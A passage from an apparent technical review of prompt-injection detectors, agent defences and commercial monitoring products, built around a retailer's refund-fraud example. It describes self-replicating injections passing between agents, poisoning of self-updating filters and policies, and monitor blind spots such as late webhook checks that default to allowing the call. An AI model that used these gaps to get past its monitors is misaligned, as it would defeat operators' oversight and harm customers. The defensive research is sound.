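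Researchers often shuffle a collection of attacks and harmless texts, train the detector on most of it and test on the rest. Suppose the collection has 1,000 attacks from an email-hacking contest, all beginning with "Subject:", and 1,000 harmless questions to a chatbot, none of which do. A detector that learns only to flag texts beginning with "Subject:" will score 100% on the test. If a shop used this detector, it would flag every honest customer's email that began this way and miss attacks that didn't, such as an instruction planted on a web page.

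In a fairer test, the researcher trains the detector on all but one family of attacks, or all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each has been left out once. If the attacks have dates, the researcher can instead train on earlier attacks and test on later ones. This is closer to what a deployed detector faces, because old attacks keep circulating alongside new ones.

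The tests should also include harmless texts that the detector has not seen. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), detectors trained on one set of documents still caught most attacks in another set, but they also flagged harmless documents in it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three fixed test sets from outside its training sources. One of them mixes attacks with harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, so a detector that only searches for those words will do badly.

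### New wording

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a detector on planted instructions that take effect only when a trigger condition occurs. The researchers had lists of opening phrases, condition words, triggers and payloads, and built the training attacks from 70% of each list and the test attacks from the other 30%. Over ten such splits, the detector caught 88.0% of the unfamiliar attacks at a 4.7% false positive rate. At the large retailer with 100,000 sessions a day, this rate would produce about 4,700 false alerts a day if each session involved one document.

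The detector ranked attacks above harmless text almost perfectly (0.9999) when it received only the planted instruction. The score fell to 0.977 when the instruction was inside an ordinary document, as it would be in practice. The paper sensibly warns against using the higher score to predict performance in deployment.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a much better result for detecting attempts to make a model reveal its developer's standing instructions. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn. Their detector, AdvGuard, caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false positives.

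However, all four families had the same goal, so the experiment doesn't test the detector on attacks with a different one. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from the same pool, which could have made them easy to recognise. With about 1,000 harmless prompts in each test, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300 false alerts a day at the retailer.

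*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a detector trained on older jailbreaks catches newer ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The detector, trained only on the first month, missed 0.2% of attacks at first. Nine months later, in the final month, it missed 5.5% at a 0.1% false positive rate and 2.5% at a 1% rate.

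This is a fairly slow decline, and Piet and colleagues found that regular retraining nearly eliminated it. But the test is easier than it sounds, because they sampled many of the jailbreaks by popularity on a sharing website, so a popular prompt from the first month could reappear later. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. The experiment mainly measures changes in wording, since the attackers' goal stayed the same and chatbot users typed the attacks directly.

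### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares random splits with held-out data most directly. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. He then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the numbers inside a language model as it processes a text. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had a ranking score of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn. Probes for three other models lost between 8 and 16.5 points.

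The loss affected both attacks and harmless texts. One dataset contains attempts to extract a password from a chatbot. The probe caught 99.5% of these when it had trained on others from the same dataset, and 79.4% when it hadn't. No other dataset in the collection was devoted to extraction, so this comes close to testing the probe on attacks with a goal it hadn't seen in training.

On a collection of ordinary business emails from the company Enron, the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. If the retailer's email were as unfamiliar to the probe, it would get about 17,400 false alerts a day. (The familiar and unfamiliar figures come from different samples of each dataset, so the comparison isn't exact.)

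Raising the probe's threshold reduces false alerts, but the probe then misses many more attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 67% of indirect injections from held-out datasets, with a 6.8% false positive rate on held-out harmless data. When Fomin raised the threshold until the false positive rate was 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.5%. PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% at the same false positive rate, far below the 97.5% that Meta measured at a 1% false positive rate on the explicit tricks it was designed for. At the stricter threshold, the probe would give the retailer about two true alerts and 400 false ones a day.

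A separate classifier could identify which dataset a sample came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This makes shortcuts like the "Subject:" example possible, especially as several datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts. But when Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, performance barely changed, so he doesn't claim that they caused the gap. He tried seven remedies, and none came close to eliminating it.

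The results also varied unpredictably between models. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks that plant instructions in tool results, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks when built on Llama-3.1-8B and none when built on Qwen-3.5-2B. A good average on held-out datasets therefore doesn't show that a detector will work on a new one.

### New routes and new goals

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released classifiers, ProtectAI-v2 and both sizes of PromptGuard 2, without retraining them. He set each classifier's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on prompts typed directly to a model, then kept that threshold for jailbreaks and for attacks hidden in emails and tables. The classifiers missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the classifier and the type of attack. Each threshold is imprecise because only about four of the 399 harmless prompts determined it, but that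 can't explain such a wide range.

All three did badly on hidden instructions that change the model's behaviour without looking harmful, such as an order to reply in code or another language. Both the way these attacks reach the model and what they aim to do are new. In a controlled comparison, Biswas varied the content of an instruction and whether it stood alone or inside a document, and found that the classifiers responded mainly to harmful-looking content. They might therefore rate a hidden request to process an approved refund as low risk.

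The classifiers were almost certain that the attacks they missed were harmless. Biswas averaged 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is a classifier's estimated chance that a text is an attack, and got between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case he could measure. Sending uncertain cases to an employee would therefore catch few of these attacks. Calibration errors are commonly averaged over all texts, which can hide this problem because most texts are harmless. One classifier had an average calibration error of 0.06 on the full test set and 0.91 on the attacks alone.

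Biswas also ran the hidden instructions on two small open models. The attacks the classifiers missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so the misses weren't just failed or badly written attacks.

Fomin's data allow a rough comparison between new routes and new goals. When he withheld every dataset of indirect injections from training instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%. When he withheld both datasets of directly harmful requests, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Those two datasets resemble each other, so training on one had evidently helped with the other. These results suggest that a new goal is harder to detect than a new route, but the evidence is weak because accuracy on indirect injections was already low when he withheld only one dataset.

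### AgentDyn and unfamiliar work

A detector can also fail because the agent's legitimate work is unfamiliar. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier benchmarks made this work too predictable. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outside sources.

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software development on GitHub, and daily life. An average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involves about three applications instead of one or two. Every task includes at least one outside instruction that the agent needs to follow, which may be, for example, an instruction on a checkout page to verify the account with a one-time password sent by email. AgentDyn also plants instructions only in places an attacker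 could plausibly reach, such as an advertisement on a web page, while AgentDojo sometimes puts them in the site owner's own text.

The wording of the attacks is not new. AgentDyn uses AgentDojo's default template, so it tests whether defences can handle a known attack amid unfamiliar work, with these results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
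|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Marking tool results as untrusted (Spotlighting) | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard had preserved 71% utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, but here it apparently misclassified helpful instructions as attacks. PromptGuard 2 did little harm when there was no attack. When there was one, it discarded the entire tool result, including information the agent needed, and 27% of attacks still succeeded. With 60 tasks, a difference of a few points between defences could be due to chance, but the drop from 53% to 10% is far too large for that.

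Li and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections. It completed 55% of tasks when it was not under attack. Of the attacks, 9% succeeded, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues consider it the most practical option they tested.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that almost no existing defence is ready for deployment needs two qualifications. *AutoDojo* (2026), which reuses AgentDyn's tasks, leaves out CaMeL because it would need extensive policies written for each setting, so CaMeL's score of zero may partly reflect a lack of preparation. *AutoDojo* also classifies 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified, whereas Li and colleagues describe all 60 as open-ended.

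The results also depend on the agent. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72% of tasks when there was no attack, and the default attack succeeded 0.9% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that newer models have trained on templates like the one this attack uses. If so, the low rate is weak evidence that the model would resist a template it hasn't encountered.

### Ordinary steps in a harmful order

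None of these experiments properly tests an attack in which a thief changes an address, reports a missing parcel and asks for a replacement. Fomin and Biswas score texts rather than sequences of actions, and Piet and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks spread over several messages. AgentDyn's tasks are long, but its attacks depend on a planted instruction.

The closest evidence is in the survey by Wang and colleagues, where MELON and Progent did little against false facts and altered account numbers. But each of those attacks changed something in a single text, so they did not test harmful sequences of steps. A fair test of sequences would need harmful and harmless runs made of the same kinds of steps, with whole patterns of fraud held out of training. Some harmful runs would still be impossible to tell from harmless ones because their records would be identical.

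### Containing an attack that no detector recognises

Attacks adapted to a known defence also succeed more often than fixed benchmark attacks, as Fomin notes, citing tests by Nasr and colleagues (2025) that got past twelve defences. Defenders reply that detection doesn't have to work every time if layered checks, limited permissions and rules on actions restrict what a missed attack can do. The shop's expected loss shows why this helps:

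```
daily loss = attacks × share missed × loss per missed attack
```

Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer faces 10 refund attacks a day, each asking for $480 on a $40 order. If its detector misses 10% of them, it loses $480 a day. If attackers switch to a new kind of attack and the detector misses 90%, it loses $4,320 a day. Capping refunds at the order's value would reduce that loss to at most $360, with the detector still missing 90%. The retailer can set the cap in advance, even though it can't know how many new attacks its detector will miss.

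Layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. A second text classifier would add little against the hidden instructions that all three of Biswas's classifiers missed. A refund cap is less likely to fail on the same attacks because it doesn't depend on wording.

The AgentDyn results give this approach some experimental support. DRIFT derives limits on actions and data from an initial plan and uses a model to judge departures from the plan. With GPT-4o, it reduced attack success from 38% to 1%. Tool Filter, which removes tools that seem irrelevant before the task begins, reduced it to 4%. The low rates for CaMeL and Progent are weaker evidence, because agents using them completed almost no work and so had few opportunities to do harm. The attack template was also familiar, so the main reason to expect such limits to hold against new attacks is still how they work, rather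 than test results.

The defences greatly reduced the useful work agents completed. DRIFT cut completed tasks from 53% to 30%. Tool Filter often removed a tool that became necessary later. Progent had trouble assigning permissions across larger sets of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, defences that control execution also used up to three times as much computing as the baseline.

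These drawbacks should be much smaller for an agent with a narrow job, such as the billing agent. AgentArmor's small loss of utility on AgentDojo's more predictable tasks is consistent with this. A general assistant that must deal with unexpected login pages and changing instructions is harder to restrict, and AgentDyn suggests that current systems restrict such assistants badly. For such an agent, the operator could leave reading and searching mostly unrestricted and require approval for payments, deletions and new recipients. Li and colleagues told their agents to finish tasks without asking the user for confirmation, so their results don't show how well this compromise would work.

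Some harmful actions also stay within sensible limits. Wang, Zou and colleagues point out that a rule on who may receive an email doesn't stop an attacker from adding a phishing advertisement to a message for a permitted recipient. The shop's support agent could send a thief's link to the customer who was expecting a reply. The shop could allow only links to its own website and the courier's, but a false statement in plain text would still get through.

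## Experiments on learning from detected attacks and stopping their spread

If the shop loses $480 to a new kind of email, it can use that email to retrain its filter or write a rule against similar emails. If a detector flags the support agent before the money leaves, the shop may still be able to protect the coordinator and the billing agent. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly in separate experiments.

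### Retraining a filter on a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of learning from attacks, using jailbreaks of chat models rather than attacks on agents that call tools. They assumed that a developer can't block every new jailbreak but can recognise a successful one afterwards, when there is time for a slower check.

One example is very little to train on, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to generate more. The model summarised how an observed jailbreak worked and then wrote others in the same style for different harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each of six jailbreak strategies. The researchers used these, along with harmless chats, to retrain Llama Guard 2, a model that checks each prompt before the chat model receives it. They set its threshold to keep the refusal rate at its previous level.

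After the filter learned from one example of each attack strategy, similar attacks succeeded 99.6% less often, averaged over three chat models, and altered versions succeeded 93.6% less often. For example, the filter trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, then faced requests in Morse code. A second method searched for text patterns written by a language model. It reduced the success rate of similar attacks by more than 93% but lost much more of its effect on altered ones, as expected of signatures.

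About 12% of attacks across both test sets got past the filter when it was retrained without the multiplied examples, compared with about 1.3% when it was retrained with all of them.

Every altered attack, including those in Morse code, came from a strategy the filter had already seen, though. *Membrane* (2026) includes a harder test, which compares retrained filters with a guard that consults a memory of past attacks before each decision. The test used six jailbreak methods, each withheld from the filters' training, and each approach did better on three of them. On a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, the memory was ahead by an average of 7.2 points on the three methods where it did better, and behind by an average of 3.0 on the others. The test conditions favoured the memory, because it could keep learning during the test and the retrained filters couldn't.

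One retrained filter in the *Membrane* comparison let almost no attacks through but refused 14.4% of harmless requests on average, about three times the memory's rate. Peng and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, which they had adjusted their threshold to prevent. However, they trained and tested on harmless prompts from the same collection of chats, so their filter may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

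None of this can start until someone notices an attack. Suppose the large retailer's detector has a 10% chance of catching each attempt at a new refund fraud. On average, it will miss nine attempts before it catches one, and at $480 each the retailer will lose $4,320. If the chance is 1%, it will miss 99 on average, and the retailer will lose about $47,500. Peng and colleagues similarly write that rapid response suits threats where each failure does little harm. A cap on refunds therefore also helps the retailer learn, because it limits the loss from each attempt missed before the first detection.

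### A memory of safety checks

For agents, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, tested a guard that builds up a list of safety checks as it works. AGrail handles each proposed action in four steps:

1. It describes the action in general terms and retrieves the checks it has stored for similar actions.
2. A language model revises these checks, merges duplicates and adds new ones.
3. A second language model deletes checks that are wrong, redundant or likely to block legitimate work. It then applies the rest, sometimes with the help of a tool.
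4. AGrail blocks the action if it fails a check, and stores the revised list for next time.

In one example, a user asks an agent to move a file. A check leads AGrail to look in the destination folder, where it finds a file of the same name that the agent would have overwritten.

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of the memory on a set of web tasks with safety rules. The figures are the share of actions that AGrail judged correctly:

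| Model and tasks | No memory | Memory fixed before the test | Memory updated during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, familiar domains | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new domains | 89.7% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, familiar domains | 67.9% | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, new domains | 65.9% | 68.0% | 77.8% |

GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, gained more from the updates than Claude did, but what it learned depended on the order of the tasks. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the tasks, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, compared with 1.2 for Claude.

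In separate tests against attacks, AGrail with Claude stopped every prompt injection aimed at an agent working in an operating system. It also blocked 4.4% of harmless actions there, while Claude without AGrail blocked half of them. On ordinary web tasks, AGrail misjudged 4 of 30 harmless cases (13%).

AGrail is only partial evidence that detecting one attack helps defend against the next. It learns from every action it processes, without labels showing which were attacks. The memory comparison also measured how well AGrail enforced safety rules and did not test it against an attacker who had already tried once.

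### Rewriting an agent's defences after a failure

Two studies from August 2026 test more direct ways of learning from attacks. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, which rewrites two parts of an agent's defences: a written security policy that the agent's model reads, and a set of rules that check its actions. HARD runs the agent on attack tasks, and a judge model picks out the traces in which the attack succeeded or the user's task failed. A second model attributes each failure to one of the two parts. A third, instructed to change as little as necessary, rewrites that part. The cycle then repeats.

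The researchers tested the result on attack tasks that HARD hadn't learned from, though they were of the same four general types. When the agent's memory already contained malicious notes, the attack success rate fell from 63.9% to 13.9% according to the paper's main table, or to 6.7% according to its text. Both figures are well below the rate with the best of three hand-written defences. The agent also completed 85.9% of its users' tasks under attack, up from 57.8%.

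HARD helped much less against an attacker who adapts. With fixed malicious requests typed directly to the agent, it cut attack success by about four-fifths, from 66.3% to 12.1%. When the attacker could revise the request after seeing how the agent responded, HARD cut attack success by only about a quarter, from 36.1% to 26.5%, while the best hand-written defence cut it to 30.1%. HARD did better when the attacker spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests, cutting attack success from 30.9% to 12.1%, or to 4.8% when it rewrote only the policy. Ruan and colleagues suggest that rules may catch the obvious cases and leave less pressure on the policy to become more general.

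*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of detection rules and adds to it when an attack gets through. It monitors for odd tool calls, file changes and network connections, then uses a model to trace these back to the text that caused them. A language model drafts a new rule. Before the rule goes live, software checks that it catches stored attacks and doesn't flag harmless cases. A rejected draft goes back for revision.

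Liang and colleagues also built a benchmark of attack techniques missing from the original library. The original rules did badly on it, and the new ones substantially reduced attack success in three agent environments. Because CAITLYN wrote the new rules in response to failures on this same benchmark, the result is better evidence that they stop repeats and variants of those attacks than that they would stop an unfamiliar technique. In other tests, the full CAITLYN system wrongly blocked 12.9% to 19.4% of harmless cases on one benchmark. Those percentages match four to six false alarms in 31 cases, a sample too small to give a reliable rate.

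### When a defence learns the wrong lesson

Every update depends on a person or model labelling the attack correctly. In the experiments, the researchers knew where the attacks were because they had planted them. The retailer has only its alerts, and more than half of those from even its best detector are false. If it fed every alert into Rapid Response, the method would try to write 1,000 imitations of each honest customer's email that had triggered one. The filter would then learn to block honest customers who write similar emails.

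Missed attacks cause the opposite problem. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a filter that learns from live traffic, points out that some earlier systems rely on a second classifier to find what the first one missed. An attack that gets past both never becomes a training example. The retailer could find some of these attacks through customers' complaints and disputed payments, which don't depend on a detector.

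A correctly labelled attack can still lead to a bad rule. Ruan and colleagues tested several models to rewrite the defences. With GPT-5.5, the success rate of attacks using poisoned memory fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of users' tasks completed under attack also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%. Performance hardly dropped on tasks with no attack present, 94.9% of which were completed. A team that tested the new rules only on ordinary tasks would have approved them and discovered during the next attack that its agents could no longer complete most of their tasks.

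*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a defence can learn from a genuine attack, write a policy that blocks it, and keep blocking legitimate work long afterwards. An attacker might want this outcome, and can cause it without tampering with the stored policies. Checking who wrote the policies wouldn't help, because the defence wrote them itself.

Planted examples can also corrupt a retrained filter. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), they can make a Rapid Response filter raise false alarms on chosen harmless topics or miss jailbreaks it was trained on. Some newer designs make it easy for outsiders to supply examples. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a jailbreak defence, periodically searches for new public datasets, chooses among them partly by popularity, and updates itself without human review. This keeps it current, but an attacker can publish a dataset and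 make it look popular.

Signing each stored example gives limited protection. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains that a signature on an entry in an agent's own memory proves that an authorised component wrote it, but not that it is true. If the thief has hijacked the support agent, the agent's report that "this customer's refund was a false alarm" will carry a valid signature. The shop would do better to check the report against the order database before learning from it.

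When developers train a neural network on new data, it can lose much of its ability on older tasks, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) groups the remedies into three types: mixing old examples into the new training data, penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, and adding new parameters for each new task. *OpenEvoShield* (2026), a detector for groups of agents, penalises changes to important parameters because retraining directly on each new round of attacks made it forget. *GRAD* (2026) keeps frozen copies of older detectors and chooses among them, but it assumes all the labelled examples are trustworthy.

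CAITLYN has some sensible precautions against bad updates. By default it waits an hour between attempts to write new rules and makes at most ten a day, so a flood of attacks can't run up a large bill. Operators can choose to share rules with other deployments, but security experts review them first. The retailer could add a trial period that records what a new rule would have blocked without blocking it. One day of trial would cover 100,000 sessions, nearly all of them harmless. If the rule flagged 500, someone could read a sample before the rule blocked any customer's refund. If a theft is moving too fast to wait a day, the retailer might prefer to apply the rule immediately, but only to large refunds.

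### How an instruction passes between agents

Improving a filter after an attack doesn't stop agents that are already passing along a malicious request. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed how such a request can spread by copying itself. An attacker plants text instructing the first agent to abandon its task, do something for the attacker, and include the same text in its output. The next agent reads that output and does the same. The text can include different instructions for different agents, so that one retrieves private data and another sends it out.

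The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent received only part of the earlier conversation, attacks succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history, because the attack stopped at any agent that failed to pass on the planted text. Planted text that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent under these conditions. GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 did, but once hijacked, it carried out the attacker's instructions more accurately.

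Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of agents that met in random pairs and talked. One agent in each town started with the planted text. The text reached all the others after about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. The spread depended on agents recalling the text from memory. When the text had no way to inflate the importance rating the system gave it, the agents stopped recalling it and the infection died out within a few turns.

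Labeling a message as coming from another agent lowered attack success by only about 5% on its own. When the label was combined with an instruction never to alter the user's request, only 3% of attacks succeeded. All the attacks were hand-written, and Lee and Tiwari expect that automatically generated ones could get around the labels.

The models in that study are now old, but the problem persists. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 injection routes in a system of six agents. Attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's design reduced this to 4.2%. The 31.2% rate is close to the 30% chance that the retailer's risk calculation assumed for a hijack passing from the support agent to the coordinator, but it doesn't confirm that assumption because it covers many different routes.

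In the shop's case, the text doesn't need to copy itself, because the coordinator's job is to pass on tasks. A detector that searches messages for repeated text would miss the thief's request.

### Cutting off a suspect agent

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of messages between agents to detect attacks. After each round of discussion, it builds a graph in which the agents are nodes and their messages are links, and converts the text into numbers that represent its meaning. A graph neural network, which combines information from each node with information from its neighbours, then estimates the chance that each agent is under attack. G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of any agent it marks as suspect, so that agent can't send messages in the next round.

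In most of the tests, the agents discussed questions while some of them tried to spread wrong answers. The researchers count attack success as the share of agents that behave wrongly. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini agents on a set of common-sense questions:

| Layout | At the start | After three rounds | After three rounds with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29% | 46% | 28% |
| Tree | 29% | 45% | 32% |
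| Star | 29% | 49% | 29% |
| Random links | 29% | 54% | 29% |

G-Safeguard mostly stopped the wrong answers from spreading but corrected few of the agents that were wrong at the start.

The researchers then trained it on groups of eight agents and used it on much larger groups without retraining:

| Number of agents | After three rounds | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
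| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

These are large reductions, and size alone doesn't seem to be an obstacle. Changing the model was more of a problem. G-Safeguard was trained on data from GPT-4o-mini agents, and in tests where attacks arrived through tools, it cut attack success among GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain from 36.5% to 3.0%. Among Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, it raised attack success in all four layouts, for example from 16.7% to 25.0% in a star. It made no difference with DeepSeek-V3 agents in a chain. The claim by Wang, Zhang and colleagues that their method generalises across models holds for many of their tests on wrong answers but not for these tests, which are closer to what the shop's agents do.

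G-Safeguard's effect on useful work is less clear. Without it, densely connected groups of DeepSeek-V3 or Llama agents ended up answering fewer than half of the common-sense questions correctly, so stopping the spread protected their performance. But the main tests all include attackers, so they don't measure how much worse a group without attackers performs when G-Safeguard silences an agent by mistake. Silencing one agent may hardly matter in a discussion among 50, but in the shop, silencing the coordinator would stop every refund.

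Timing is another obstacle. G-Safeguard acts at the end of a round, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already been compromised by then. The shop's agents handle the $480 request in a single round, so the money is gone before a second could begin. To prevent this, the shop would have to hold each message until the check had finished. Even then, G-Safeguard only stops an agent from sending messages, so a hijacked billing agent could still call the refund tool.

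Newer systems try to be more selective. *INFA-Guard* (2026) also represents the agents as a graph and aims to account for infection, when an initially uncompromised agent starts passing on harmful content. *PropGuard* (2026) traces harmful content back through the messages to its source and tries to repair the damage while leaving harmless messages alone. In the shop, PropGuard could discard one refund task instead of blocking all of the coordinator's messages. Both are new methods, so neither independently replicates the G-Safeguard experiments.

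### From one alert to changed permissions

None of these studies tests the whole loop, in which a detection in one agent changes the permissions of the agents connected to it. HARD rewrites the defences of a single agent. CAITLYN can share a new rule with other deployments, but its end-to-end tests run each agent separately. When G-Safeguard detects an attack in a connected group, it cuts messages but leaves every agent's tools and data access unchanged. Ma and colleagues' experiment with expired authorisations tests only the last step, whether a gate enforces a permission that has changed since the task began.

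The retailer could test the loop on a copy of its own system. It would plant harmless test instructions in some emails, let the detector on the support agent raise its usual mix of true and false alerts, and have each alert lower the billing agent's refund limit for an hour. A second copy would receive the same emails but keep its refund limit unchanged. Comparing the two would show how much money the lower limit saved and how many honest customers had to wait for refunds. The test would also show whether the detector, the risk calculation and the permission change together took less time than the refund took to go out.

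## What deployed monitoring products record and block

Commercial products observe agents at three points: just before a tool call, in the agent's hosting environment and cloud logs, and in the kernel of the machine the agent runs on. Most public information about these products comes from their vendors. Vendor documentation is fairly good evidence of what data a product receives and what it can block, but not of how many attacks it catches.

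### Just before a tool call

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's service for building agents. An organisation can connect its agents there to a checking service, which may be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or a system of its own. The connection uses a webhook, a message that one system automatically sends to another's web address when something happens. Microsoft's guide for developers sets out the exchange:

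1. The agent's model chooses a tool and fills in the parameters.
2. Before the tool runs, Copilot Studio sends the checking service the proposed call, the user's message and identifiers for the agent and conversation. It can also send recent chat, the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's reason for choosing the tool.
3. The service replies "allow" or "block", and can add a reason.
4. Copilot Studio either runs the tool or skips it.

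In the guide's example, an agent is about to email a customer with a blind copy to hacker@evil.com. The service blocks the call and identifies the suspicious field.

When Defender blocks a call, the user gets a notice, the agent's activity history shows the blocked call with an error message, and an informational alert appears in the Defender portal. The alert requires a separate connection to Microsoft 365. Without that connection, Defender still blocks calls but the portal shows no alerts, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. The security team might then not learn of an attack, and so wouldn't search other mailboxes for the same hidden line.

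Microsoft's Defender researchers illustrate the check with invented scenarios. In one, an employee plants instructions in a shared document. An agent that summarises documents reads them, opens a file of transactions that the employee can't access, and tries to email the contents to an outside address. Defender blocks the email, but the agent has already read the file. In another, a visitor questions a public support chatbot to find out what tools and data it has, and Defender blocks the resulting tool calls. Microsoft doesn't report how often Defender catches such attacks, or how often it blocks honest customers who ask what the chatbot can do.

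In the shop example, the webhook request for the support agent's third call could contain enough information to catch the theft: the email with its hidden line, the $40 order from the database and the proposed $480 task. The billing agent's later request may lack the email, because that agent received its task from the coordinator. A checking service could link the two requests using the format's optional field for a parent agent's identifier.

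A service may also ignore much of the data it receives. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* explains that its product, AIDR, analyses only the tool's name and inputs, although Copilot Studio sends other data too. AIDR might detect a forbidden address in those inputs, but it couldn't compare the $480 with the $40 in the database. Buyers should therefore ask which fields a product analyses.

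The check also skips "classic" agents, which follow fixed flows instead of letting a model choose the tools. It never runs straight after a tool returns its result, so an instruction planted in the result reaches the agent's model before the checking service can inspect it.

Other products do inspect results. Microsoft Defender, in a preview for the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, scans the user's prompt, each proposed tool call and each tool response. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has a comparable check at the gateway between agents and their tools. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the check evaluates the inputs of every call through the gateway and the outputs of every authorised action, and can block prompt injections.

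For agents built with Foundry, another Microsoft service, the extra Defender coverage that Microsoft lists is near-real-time alerts. These may arrive after the action, so Defender coverage doesn't guarantee blocking.

### When the check takes too long

Copilot Studio gives the checking service one second to reply. Microsoft's developer guide states that the agent treats a late reply as "allow" and runs the tool. Microsoft's setup guide repeats this, but it also describes a setting for late replies and errors. By default the agent continues, but an administrator can choose to block the query instead. CrowdStrike also states that Copilot Studio applies the administrator's chosen setting. The agent therefore probably runs the tool after a late reply unless someone has changed the default. A customer could confirm this by connecting a test service that waits two seconds before replying "block".

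Both settings have drawbacks when checks are late. Suppose the large retailer's 100,000 daily sessions involve five tool calls each, and 0.5% of checks are late (both figures are invented). Under the default, 2,500 calls a day would run unchecked. Under the stricter setting, Copilot Studio would interrupt nearly 2,500 sessions a day, almost all of them harmless. Administrators configure the check separately for each environment, so the retailer could put the billing agent in its own environment with the stricter setting and leave the support agent on the default.

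The limit also rules out slow detectors such as AgentWatcher. If the retailer wants a slower model to examine every refund, it could have the refund tool accept the request but hold the payment until the model finishes.

### The hosting environment and cloud logs

Google's service monitors agents that run on its own hosting platform, Agent Runtime. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, a watcher process collects information about the programs, scripts and code libraries running in the agent's environment. The service looks for signs of a break-in, such as known malware, a command that searches for private keys, or a reverse shell, which gives an outsider a command line on the machine. A machine-learning model analyses Bash and Python scripts. Google claims this model can identify novel malicious code because it doesn't rely on signatures, but gives no detection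 rate for known or novel code.

A second group of detectors works mainly from audit logs, which record requests to Google's cloud services. One detector reports an agent as high severity if it copies data from the company's BigQuery database to a destination outside the company. Another reports an agent whose attempted changes repeatedly fail because it lacks permission. If an agent looks up its own permissions, the finding is low severity if the request was authorised and high severity if it wasn't.

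Google Cloud's index of findings also includes an agent granting a sensitive role and the use of an AI service from a new geographical location. The second finding might reveal that someone has stolen an agent's key.

None of the listed detectors examines the customer's email, the agent's reasoning or the messages between agents. The service would probably miss the $480 refund, because the refund doesn't launch a strange program or export a database. It would miss a poisoned note in an agent's memory and a false claim about an empty parcel for the same reason. It could catch an injection that makes the agent run malicious code, but only by detecting what the code does. A customer would need another product to check prompts and tool calls.

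The watcher can take up to a minute to start, so a short task could finish before it collects anything. Once the watcher is running, the service reports its findings in near-real time instead of holding the action.

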